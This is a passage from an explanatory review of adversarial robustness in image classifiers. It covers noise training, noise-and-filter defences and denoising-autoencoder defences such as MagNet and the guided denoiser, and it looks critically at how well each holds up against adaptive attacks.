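| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Noise training made almost no difference. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise changes any weighted sum of the pixels by zero on average, so it often makes the task no harder and sometimes makes it easier. Likewise, in the toy classifier, six of the 16 ways to add or subtract 0.15 at each pixel raise the correct label's score, four leave it unchanged and six lower it. Only one of the last six flips the label, and adversarial training always uses that one.

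"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that dropout doesn't significantly reduce vulnerability. In one experiment, the averaged predictions of twelve networks trained with dropout were wrong on 91.1% of the examples that FGSM, a one-step attack, generated against the whole group. The experiment has no matching group trained without dropout, and it doesn't separate the effect of dropping pixels from that of dropping hidden units.

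The sum of absolute weights sets the worst shift, but penalising that sum did not help when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on the first layer of their networks. Even a small penalty left the network misclassifying more than 5% of its training images, and smaller ones brought no benefit. In logistic regression, adversarial training instead subtracts ε · Σ|wᵢ| from the correct label's score inside the loss. Once the score is high enough, the loss is close to zero and puts little pressure on the weights, whereas a penalty added to the loss continues to shrink them.

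### What errors in noise reveal

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two signs of the same weakness. They start from a formula that is exact for linear classifiers. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ√(Σwᵢ²), and the L2 distance to the boundary is the score divided by √(Σwᵢ²). The error rate μ on noisy copies of an image therefore determines the distance to its nearest error:

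distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction μ of the area under the curve to its left. For the toy classifier, the distance is 0.7/3.16 = 0.22, and noise with σ = 0.15 causes an error about 7% of the time.

Ford and colleagues give an example using a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. If 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 are misclassified, there is a misclassified point at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A network can therefore have a low error rate in heavy noise and still have an adversarial example very close to the clean image.

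They compared the formula with several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images were close to the line the formula predicts. Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training increased the noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

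They conclude that noise training "moderately improves adversarial robustness", though less than adversarial training does. They show the accuracies under PGD only in a chart.

Two differences may explain why this result is more favourable than the one on MNIST. The first is the size of the noise. Ford and colleagues trained with noise of standard deviation up to 0.4, about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget of 8/255, while the MNIST noise was no larger than the attack. In a linear model, random noise has to be much larger than a deliberately chosen change to shift the output by the same amount.

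They also measured distance differently. In a linear model, the damage from random noise and from the worst L2 change both depend on the Euclidean norm of the weights, so training that reduces one reduces the other. The damage from the worst L-infinity change depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which can stay the same while the Euclidean norm falls, as in the two-pixel example.

### How far the link goes

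For any classifier, a theorem about Gaussian distributions limits how far images with Gaussian noise can typically be from the nearest error. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies are misclassified, at least half of all the copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a bound linking error rate to the distance from the nearest error, but for a simple artificial data set.

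Under the theorem, half of the noisy images at σ = 0.1 can be at least 0.5 away from an error only if the classifier gets no more than about 3 in 10 million noisy images wrong. Noise training leaves error rates far above this. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

The theorem shows that adversarial examples are close when errors in noise are frequent, but not that they are far away when errors are rare. One ImageNet network labelled a panda photograph "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time when random noise was added. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, but PGD found one at 0.189. The error rate for one wrong label is also a poor guide to the distance from the others. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found "indri",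 a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

MNIST is a clear exception to the link between resisting attacks and resisting random noise. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues resists small L-infinity changes, but it is less accurate than an ordinary network on images with random noise. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise at a rate of 20%, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

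Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, which treats each pixel as either ink or blank. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't turn a blank pixel into ink, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 does so about 5% of the time. The network has become robust to attacks within that limit without becoming robust to noise, which a linear classifier can't do.

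The link is also weak for corruptions that don't resemble noise. An ordinary network was 85.7% accurate on the most severe loss of contrast in a CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark. Adversarial training lowered this to 55.3%, and training on Gaussian noise of up to 0.1 lowered it to 19.4%. Averaged over all the corruptions, however, adversarial training raised accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, and training on noise raised it to 81.2%. Testing a claimed defence on noise is a useful check, but it can't replace testing it against an attack.

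### Dropping repetitive texture

Some later training methods choose more carefully what to damage. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces InfoDrop, a method designed to make classifiers rely less on texture and more on shape. InfoDrop drops hidden units in the early layers rather than pixels. It is more likely to drop a unit if the patch that unit receives looks like the patches around it, as in plain sky or fur, and less likely if the patch contains an edge or a corner.

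The method compares each patch with every patch in its neighbourhood, including itself, and adds up the similarities. If all nine patches in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood are identical, the total is 9. If the central patch resembles none of the others, the total is about 1. A temperature setting controls how strongly the total affects which units are dropped. At a temperature of 1, the unit that receives the repeated patch is nine times as likely as the unit that receives the distinctive one to be picked for dropping in each random draw. At very high temperatures, every unit is equally likely to be picked, as in ordinary dropout.

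Shi and colleagues tested InfoDrop on CIFAR-10 using PGD at three L-infinity budgets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 55.26% | 7.99% | 0.01% |
| InfoDrop | 94.08% | 59.35% | 12.41% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial | 86.62% | 82.03% | 77.44% | 42.05% |
| Adversarial with InfoDrop | 86.50% | 82.06% | 77.41% | 43.19% |

InfoDrop by itself gained about four points against very small changes and nothing useful at the standard budget. When added to adversarial training, it gained 1.1 points at 8/255 and essentially nothing at the smaller budgets. The results come without a margin of error, so the 1.1-point gain could be partly luck.

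Shi and colleagues remove InfoDrop after training and briefly retrain the network on clean images. PGD on the finished network therefore counts as an adaptive attack, although a more varied set of attacks might lower the figures.

InfoDrop helped more against random noise. On photographs from another data set, it raised accuracy under mild Gaussian noise from 66.4% to 69.6%, even though training included no noisy images. It lowered accuracy under several kinds of blur, which damages the edges that the method emphasises.

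### Noise combined with a filter

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. The method adds Gaussian noise to each image and then smooths it with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of very different brightness. A pixel of brightness 0.7 would blend mostly with a neighbour of 0.8 and hardly at all with one of 0.2, so edges stay sharp.

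The noise and filter stay on at prediction time, as noise also does in randomised smoothing, a method with provable guarantees. The results therefore don't show what noise in training achieves alone. Random noise also makes the gradient unreliable, so Stalder and colleagues included an adaptive attack called expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training:

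| Processing | Clean | L-infinity attack, 0.03 | EoT attack, 0.03 | L2 attack, 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |

EoT removed about half of the protection that noise appeared to give, with or without the filter. Noise helped more against the L2 attack, as expected from the linear model, but the attacks' budgets aren't equal. A change of 0.03 to all 3,072 values has an L2 length of 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget in the table.

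On a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, noise alone worked about as well as noise with the filter. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, noise alone raised accuracy from 10.9% to 38.2%, and noise with the filter raised it to 37.9%. Under EoT, accuracy was 36.1% with noise alone and 37.1% with both, a difference well within the spread between training runs.

The best results came from adding the noise and filter to adversarial training. This raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 64.4% to 73.1%, or to 70.9% under AutoAttack with EoT. The largest network reached 74.3% under ordinary AutoAttack, slightly above the 73.7% of the previous best model of this type, and used about 35% of that model's training compute. Its accuracy was 73.0% under AutoAttack with EoT, so the lead disappears when the attack accounts for the noise. Its clean accuracy was also lower than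 the previous best model's, at 90.1% compared with 93.7%.

Stalder and colleagues built another adaptive attack against their own defence. The attack computes the change on filtered images without noise. The defence still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the standard budget. At larger budgets, its advantage was much smaller under this attack than under the others, and Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking by the filter had inflated the other results. Someone else's attack might lower the figures further, as happened with the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined in 2020.

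## Does a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier stop an attacker?

A denoising autoencoder undoes most of the damage from attackers who ignore it. An attacker who accounts for it can usually defeat it, sometimes with a smaller change to the input than the classifier alone would require. Gu and Rigazio (2014) found both effects in an early test, *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

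### Cleaning up an oblivious attack

Gu and Rigazio trained four MNIST classifiers with test errors between 0.9% and 2.0%. To attack an image x, they searched for the change r that gave the lowest value of

c · |r| + L(x + r, l)

where l is the wrong label that the attacker wants and c sets how much the size of the change counts. They adjusted c until at least 99% of the altered images fooled the classifier.

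Even simple filters reversed some of these attacks. For the smallest classifier, a light blur reduced the error on adversarial examples from 99.9% to 43.5% and raised the error on clean images from 1.8% to 2.6%.

Denoising autoencoders did much better. Gu and Rigazio trained them on digits with Gaussian noise and no adversarial examples. They also trained ordinary autoencoders to turn each classifier's adversarial examples back into the original digits. The table gives the error on adversarial examples computed on the bare classifier:

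| Classifier | No defence | Denoiser, noise 0.1 | Denoiser, noise 0.5 | Autoencoder trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 4.9% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| Built on an autoencoder | 99.6% | 11.5% | 16.3% | 2.7% |
| Convolutional | 100% | 9.1% | 15.3% | 2.6% |

The autoencoders in the last column also worked on adversarial examples made for the other three classifiers, with errors between 2.2% and 9.2%. Gu and Rigazio concluded that adversarial changes have a simple structure that is easy to remove.

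### Attacking the whole system

An autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer neural network, so the same attack works on it. Gu and Rigazio ran the attack on each classifier together with the autoencoder trained on its adversarial examples. It needed less distortion than before:

| Classifier | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, autoencoder and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 |
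| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Built on an autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The paper defines distortion as the average squared change per pixel, (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)². Taken literally, a distortion of 0.084 means a typical change of √0.084 = 0.29 per pixel, which would be easy to see. The formula is probably missing a square root. With the root, the typical change is 0.084 per pixel, close to the 0.06 that Szegedy and colleagues had reported for MNIST with the method that Gu and Rigazio adapted. On either reading, fooling the whole system takes a smaller change than fooling the classifier alone. It is 40 to 59% as large if the reported figures include the root, and 63 to 77% as large if they don't.

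Gu and Rigazio say that the denoisers trained on Gaussian noise have the same weakness, but they give no distortion figures for them.

### Why the combined system fails

A denoiser D consists of ordinary network layers, so the chain rule carries the attacker's gradient through it:

∇ₓ L(f(D(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · g

Here g is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image D(x), and J(x) is the denoiser's Jacobian, which describes how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. Multiplying g by J(x)ᵀ discards the changes that the denoiser would remove and keeps those it lets through.

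Suppose that the two pixels of every clean image are equal, and that the correct label is "bright" when their value is above 0.5. A classifier computes

score = 3 × first pixel − second pixel − 1

and outputs "bright" when the score is positive. This is correct for every clean image. The score of (0.7, 0.7) is 0.4, and an attacker can make it negative by lowering the first pixel and raising the second by slightly more than 0.1.

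If all brightness levels are about equally common, the best denoiser for Gaussian noise replaces both pixels with their average. An oblivious attack moves the pixels in opposite directions, so their average stays at 0.7 and the denoiser removes the whole change. The gradient of the score is (3, −1) for the classifier alone but (1, 1) for the denoiser and classifier together. An adaptive attacker who computes the combined gradient can flip the label by lowering both pixels by slightly more than 0.2.

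This denoiser doubles the change the attacker needs, but a different denoiser can reduce it. Suppose that (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) are the only clean images, that 95% of the training images are dark, and that the training noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. By Bayes' rule, a noisy image whose pixels average 0.647 is equally likely to have come from the dark image or the bright one. Below that average, the best denoiser's output is closer to the dark image, and the classifier outputs "dark". The attacker can therefore get the bright image classified as dark by lowering both pixels by only a little over 0.05.

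| System | Oblivious attack on (0.7, 0.7) | Adaptive attack on (0.7, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the averaging denoiser | never succeeds | 0.20 |
| With the denoiser trained mostly on dark images | never succeeds | 0.05 |

The figures are the sizes of the smallest L-infinity changes that cause an error. The two denoisers look equally good under the oblivious attack, although one halves the change needed to cause an error and the other doubles it.

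The denoiser trained mostly on dark images had no labels to learn from, so its training did not penalise it for placing the switch from dark to bright so close to the bright image. It also enlarges changes to inputs that lie between the two classes. Lowering the pixels from 0.7 to 0.647 lowers its output from 0.60 to 0.50, almost twice as much. The two-point denoiser discussed earlier enlarged changes even more midway between its classes.

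Gu and Rigazio offer a similar explanation for their results, though they didn't test it directly. They suggest that because the autoencoder learned nothing about the classification task, it may have more blind spots that affect the label.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, found that APE-GAN, a network trained to turn adversarial examples back into natural-looking images, enlarged the perturbations in their adversarial examples. The average distance from the original image rose from 4.3 to 5.8 after cleaning, and faint lines added by the attack became more pronounced.

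### Making the classifier less sensitive

Gu and Rigazio responded by changing the classifier's own training. Their deep contractive network adds a penalty at every layer:

loss = L(x, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, h₀ is the image, and λⱼ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm measures how strongly a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The network's slope is the product of its layers' slopes, so keeping each one small limits the product. The penalty is related to the smoothness penalty that Bishop derived from training with noise, but it applies to each layer separately.

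The penalty increased the distortion that an attacker needed by 8 to 27%, depending on the classifier, and raised the error on clean images by up to 0.5 points. For the classifier with two layers of 200 units, the distortion needed rose from 0.087 to 0.102. Training with Gaussian input noise of 0.1 instead raised it to 0.095, and using both raised it to 0.108. The attack still succeeded on every image because it had no fixed limit on distortion. The gain is modest, but the penalty did increase the distortion needed, unlike the autoencoder.

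### MagNet and the attack that defeated it

Some later defences let the system refuse to classify an image. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combined detectors with a "reformer", an autoencoder that cleans the images the detectors let through. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoders were trained as denoisers with Gaussian noise of 0.025.

One kind of detector uses the reconstruction error, the distance between an image and the autoencoder's copy of it. An autoencoder trained on normal images should copy them more accurately than unusual ones. MagNet rejects an image if the error exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector would reject at most 0.1% of the clean validation images. Another kind of detector, which they used on CIFAR-10, compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and for the autoencoder's copy. A large difference suggests an attack.

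The detectors are meant to catch large changes, which should push an image far from normal data, and the reformer is meant to remove small ones. On CIFAR-10, MagNet did worst against changes of medium strength, which were too large for the reformer to repair reliably but too small for the detectors to catch reliably. It still handled more than 80% of those images correctly.

MagNet's accuracy exceeded 99% on nine of ten MNIST attacks computed on the bare classifier, counting a rejected adversarial example as a correct decision. Six of the ten attacks were weak, leaving the undefended classifier with between 72% and 97% accuracy. The results against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack are more impressive, because that attack reduced the undefended classifiers to 0% accuracy and MagNet raised it to 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1%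 on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

How the size of the change is measured also affects the result. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that MagNet is less effective against attacks that limit the L1 size of the change (the sum of the absolute changes at all pixels), even when the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

Meng and Chen acknowledged that MagNet does not withstand an attacker who knows its parameters. When they ran the attack through the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded. They proposed keeping the parameters secret, like a cipher's key, and having the defender train several autoencoders and pick one at random for each use. In a CIFAR-10 test with eight autoencoders and no detectors, they computed each attack on one autoencoder and tested it on a random one, and accuracy was about 81%.

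That figure depends mainly on the attacker's odds of guessing which autoencoder the defender uses. Accuracy was close to 0% when both used the same autoencoder and about 92% when they used different ones. With eight to choose from, the attacker guesses wrong 7/8 of the time, so the average accuracy is 7/8 × 92%, or about 81%. The test shows that an attack on one autoencoder rarely works on another, but the attacker didn't try to fool several at once.

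Carlini and Wagner did. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a single change that would work against all of them, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (classifier loss summed over the reformers) + d · (excess error summed over the detectors)

The classifier loss is lower when the classifier gives the cleaned image the attacker's chosen wrong label. The excess error is the amount by which a detector's reading exceeds its threshold, so it is zero for an image the detector accepts. The attackers used a stricter threshold than the defender's to leave a safety margin.

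Changes that fooled all 32 copies usually fooled the defender's separate set of 16 as well. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images without access to the defender's parameters:

| Data | Average L2 change, no defence | Average L2 change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet therefore increased the size of the change an attacker needed by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. This is some protection, though Carlini and Wagner say that a more careful search would have found smaller changes. In the same paper, training a classifier on Gaussian noise increased the required change by about 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10. The classifiers differed, so the comparison is rough, but MagNet's several autoencoders and detectors gave protection of the same order as noise training.

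### Small errors that grow

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) focused on the loss used to train the denoiser. They trained their denoisers on adversarial examples instead of random noise, using ImageNet photographs and Inception v3, a standard classifier.

They first compared two denoisers that minimised the error in the pixels. One was a denoising autoencoder with a narrow middle layer. The other was a U-net, which adds direct connections between the encoder and the decoder so that fine detail can bypass the narrow part. The U-net estimates the adversarial change and subtracts it from the image. The table gives results against oblivious attacks of up to 4 or 16 brightness steps:

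| Denoiser | Pixel error after cleaning (16 steps) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 4 steps | Accuracy, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0164 | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |

The U-net removed over 60% of the pixel error from the stronger attack, but accuracy was slightly lower than with no denoiser. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error but gave far higher accuracy. It blurred the photographs, which lowered accuracy on clean images by 18 points but probably destroyed more of the pattern that misled the classifier.

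Liao and colleagues attribute the U-net's failure to error amplification. They measured the disturbance at each layer as

‖fₗ(cleaned image) − fₗ(original image)‖ / ‖fₗ(original image)‖

where fₗ is the output of layer l. A small residue of the adversarial change grows as it passes through the classifier. If each of five layers doubled the relative disturbance, for example, a residue of 2% in the pixels would become 64% at the output.

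Their high-level representation guided denoiser therefore minimises the difference in one of the classifier's last layers:

loss = ‖fₗ(D(x′)) − fₗ(x)‖

The denoiser takes an adversarial example x′ and is trained so that the classifier responds to its output as it does to the clean image x, which requires no labels. The denoiser can leave an error in the pixels if the classifier hardly responds to it, but it has to remove even a tiny error that the classifier would amplify.

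The guided denoiser won a defence competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference by a large margin. Liao and colleagues also report that it protected classifiers other than the one used to train it. They call some of their tests "white-box", which usually means that the attacker knows everything, but they note in a footnote that the correct term under Carlini and Wagner's definition is "oblivious".

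Athalye and Carlini re-examined the guided denoiser in 2018. According to Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, they concluded that it provides no security against an attacker who knows the defence. Li and colleagues also ran their own adaptive tests on smaller images. Under PGD, accuracy with the guided denoiser was 1.3% on MNIST and 9.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.6% and 10.4% without any defence.

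The guided loss addresses error amplification only for the adversarial examples in the training set, which came from attacks on classifiers without a denoiser. An adaptive attacker looks for changes to the input that the denoiser handles badly, and training included no such changes.

### High scores against attackers who ignore the denoiser

In *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, Goel (2020) compared several defences on MNIST and recommended denoising autoencoders where computing power allows. Goel's denoiser compresses each digit to 16 numbers and then reconstructs it. Goel trained it for 30 passes through digits with random noise and two through adversarial examples.

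| System | Clean accuracy | FGSM, budget 0.1 | PGD, budgets 0.1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 98% | 23% | 20% |
| Denoiser and classifier | 95% | 84% | 65% |

Goel doesn't state which network the attacks were computed on, but describes passing a test batch of adversarial examples through the denoiser and then the unchanged classifier. This suggests that Goel made the examples beforehand by attacking the classifier alone. If so, the attack was oblivious to the denoiser, and the 84% and 65% don't measure how well the defence works against an attacker who uses the gradient of the whole system.

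The iterated attack also seems to have been weak. It left the undefended classifier with 20% accuracy, only slightly less than one step of FGSM did. In tests by Li and colleagues, PGD with a budget of 0.3 reduced an undefended MNIST classifier's accuracy to 1.6%.

Goel's ranking of the defences has similar problems. Adversarial training reached only 61% accuracy under FGSM, but Goel generated the adversarial examples once, before training, instead of generating new ones against the network as it trained. Rounding every pixel to black or white did better than the denoiser at a budget of 0.1, with 91% accuracy, but fell to 5% at 0.3. Goel set the rounding threshold at 30% of full brightness, so a change of 0.1 can't turn a blank pixel white, while a change of 0.3 can bring a blank pixel up to the threshold. Dropout at prediction time scored slightly below the denoiser.

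When the whole system misclassified an adversarial example, Goel often traced the error to the denoiser. In one case, the classifier labelled the denoised version of a 4 as a 9.

Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, reported even higher accuracy against attackers described as unaware of the defence. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.25, their denoiser raised a classifier's accuracy on MNIST from 2.55% to 95.96%. They had trained the denoiser on FGSM examples with the same budget, computed on a classifier of the same design.

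The denoiser did less well when the attacker instead used a classifier of a different design. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.5, accuracy with the denoiser was 95.55% against attacks made with the same design and 78.37% against attacks made with the other, so the attacker who knew less about the classifier did more damage. This suggests that the denoiser had partly learned the pattern of one classifier's adversarial examples, rather than how to recover digits in general.

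Sahay and colleagues left out attackers who know the defence because they considered such knowledge highly unlikely. But the attack on MagNet shows that an attacker can train a similar system instead of obtaining the defender's parameters.

### Training against adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and used adversarial training on the autoencoder alone. They recomputed the attack throughout training, using the gradient of the whole system:

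min over autoencoder weights φ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(f(D(x + δ)), y) + λ · (difference between D(x) and x) ]

The first term requires the correct label on attacked images. The second keeps clean images recognisable, and λ sets its weight. On MNIST, Li and colleagues set λ to 0, so the autoencoder only had to produce something the classifier would label correctly and did not have to restore the image.

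The results under adaptive attacks were much better than those of the guided denoiser:

| Test | No defence | Adversarially trained autoencoder | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 41.1% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, PGD | 1.6% | 94.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.2% | 63.5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 22.6% | 50.8% | 52.1% |
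| CIFAR-10, PGD | 10.4% | 43.6% | 48.2% |

An autoencoder can therefore provide real resistance to an adaptive attacker, but only after the same kind of training that would harden the classifier itself. Training the classifier gave better results in every row. With the autoencoder, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images also fell by almost 26 points.

Testing only against oblivious attackers would have missed much of the remaining weakness. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's accuracy was 62.8% under oblivious PGD, almost the same as on clean images, but 43.6% under adaptive PGD.

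Even the adaptive results may be too high. Li and colleagues used ten steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, tested 1,000 images per attack, and reported a single training run. They also used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, with no fixed limit on its size. The autoencoder system kept 82.7% accuracy under this attack on MNIST but only 0.2% on CIFAR-10. Without a limit, the attack could replace one digit with another, so the MNIST figure means that the search often failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

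The main advantage of training the autoencoder is that it can protect other classifiers without retraining. With an autoencoder trained for one MNIST classifier, three other convolutional classifiers kept 88 to 91% accuracy under adaptive PGD, and a classifier with a very different design kept 71.8%. Training the autoencoder with three classifiers at once raised that last figure to 85.4%, even though the three didn't include the very different design. Li and colleagues didn't test this on CIFAR-10.

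### Denoising inside the classifier

A denoiser can also clean the values in a hidden layer. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) argue that this should be easier than cleaning pixels because the data have a simpler structure in hidden layers. In one MNIST experiment, they compared the reconstruction errors of adversarial and clean examples. As they made the autoencoder smaller, the difference quickly disappeared for autoencoders on pixels but stayed fairly constant for those on hidden values.

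A fortified layer adds Gaussian noise to the hidden values and passes them through a small denoising autoencoder. The rest of the network uses the result. All parts train together on four losses:

- the classification loss on clean images
- the classification loss on adversarial examples
- the error in restoring the hidden values of a clean image after adding noise
- the error in recovering the clean image's hidden values from those of its adversarial example

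Lamb and colleagues tested the networks with attacks that had full access to them, and compared them with adversarial training alone:

| Test | Adversarial training | With fortified layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, budget 0.3 | 96.36% | 97.97% |
| MNIST, PGD, budget 0.1 | 96.98% | 98.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), PGD, budget 0.1 | 77.49% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, budget 0.03 | 79.34% | 81.80% |

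The gains are between 1 and 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, an autoencoder that worked on the pixels but was trained to match the hidden values reached 79.77%, so most of the improvement came from placing the autoencoder in a hidden layer.

Denoising random noise appears to have contributed very little. Without the loss for recovering hidden values from adversarial examples, accuracy under FGSM on MNIST was 96.46%, only 0.1 points higher than with adversarial training alone. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that fortified layers improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

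On MNIST, simply replacing the ReLUs in the ordinary network with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of negative values, raised its accuracy under FGSM to 99.2%, higher than the fortified network's 97.97%. Lamb and colleagues conclude that their own and earlier baselines had been too weak.

The FGSM results on CIFAR-10 are also doubtful. When the budget was raised tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3, the fortified network's accuracy fell only from 81.80% to 80.47%, and the comparison network's accuracy rose slightly. Such an increase should do far more harm. The networks were trained on the same one-step attack used to test them, and Mądry and colleagues had found that such training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD.

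Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking on Fashion-MNIST. They increased PGD's budget, and the attack eventually succeeded, as it should if the gradient is useful. This result supports the Fashion-MNIST results but doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 ones.

### Autoencoder defences in 2025

Some later purification defences use diffusion models, but researchers have also kept developing denoisers that clean an image in one pass. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) placed a small autoencoder trained only on clean images in front of YOLOv5, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs.

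The attack adds Perlin noise, a wavy pattern used in computer graphics to imitate natural textures. It doesn't use the gradient of the detector or the autoencoder, so it is weaker than an ordinary oblivious attack. The score in the table is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects in the right places. Under a stricter overlap requirement, the predicted box must match the true one more closely.

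| Images | Average over overlaps of 50 to 95% | 50% overlap | 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With noise, after the autoencoder | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The autoencoder recovered about 5% of the lost average score. It helped more with rough locations but made precise ones slightly worse, which Song and colleagues attribute to lost detail. They didn't test gradient-based attacks or an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. The recovery may be small partly because the autoencoder was simple, but the result is no evidence of protection against a capable attacker.

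In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used a much more elaborate denoiser. It first applies a wavelet transform, which separates an image into a coarse version and several layers of detail. Transformer layers then combine information from both to reconstruct a clean image. Pramanick and colleagues chose this design because they found that attacks mostly alter the fine detail.

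The four-pixel image shows why a denoiser can't simply discard that detail. A basic wavelet transform turns (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) into an average of 0.5, a left–right difference of 0.25, a top–bottom difference of 0 and a diagonal difference of 0.05. The chosen change of ±0.15 leaves the average unchanged and lowers the left–right difference to 0.10. Discarding the differences would remove the attack, but it would also remove the information that the image is brighter on the left. Pramanick and colleagues likewise note that removing the detail would lower accuracy on clean images.

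After training the denoiser, they freeze it and retrain the classifier on denoised adversarial examples, so that the classifier can adapt to any errors left in the denoiser's output. They report much higher accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with either a denoiser or adversarial training alone. However, the method as described cleans images that have already been attacked. Li and colleagues instead computed each attack through the autoencoder and classifier together, which exposed the guided denoiser's weakness.

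## Do diffusion models make better denoising defences?

A denoising autoencoder usually trains at one noise level and cleans an image in a single pass, while a diffusion model trains at many noise levels and cleans in many small steps. Diffusion models are best known for generating images, but they can also clean inputs for a classifier. In early tests, this defence outperformed adversarial training. Much of that advantage disappeared under stronger attacks, and researchers still disagree about how much protection remains.

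### One denoiser for every noise level

Training mixes a clean image x with Gaussian noise ε at a random level t:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

The factor α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises, so the image fades while the noise grows. The network receives x(t) and t and learns to estimate ε by minimising the squared error. Subtracting the estimated noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image, so the network is in effect a denoising autoencoder that also receives the noise level.

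To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step it estimates the noise, removes a small part of it and, in the usual version, adds back a little fresh noise. Each step follows the score, the direction in which noisy images become more common.

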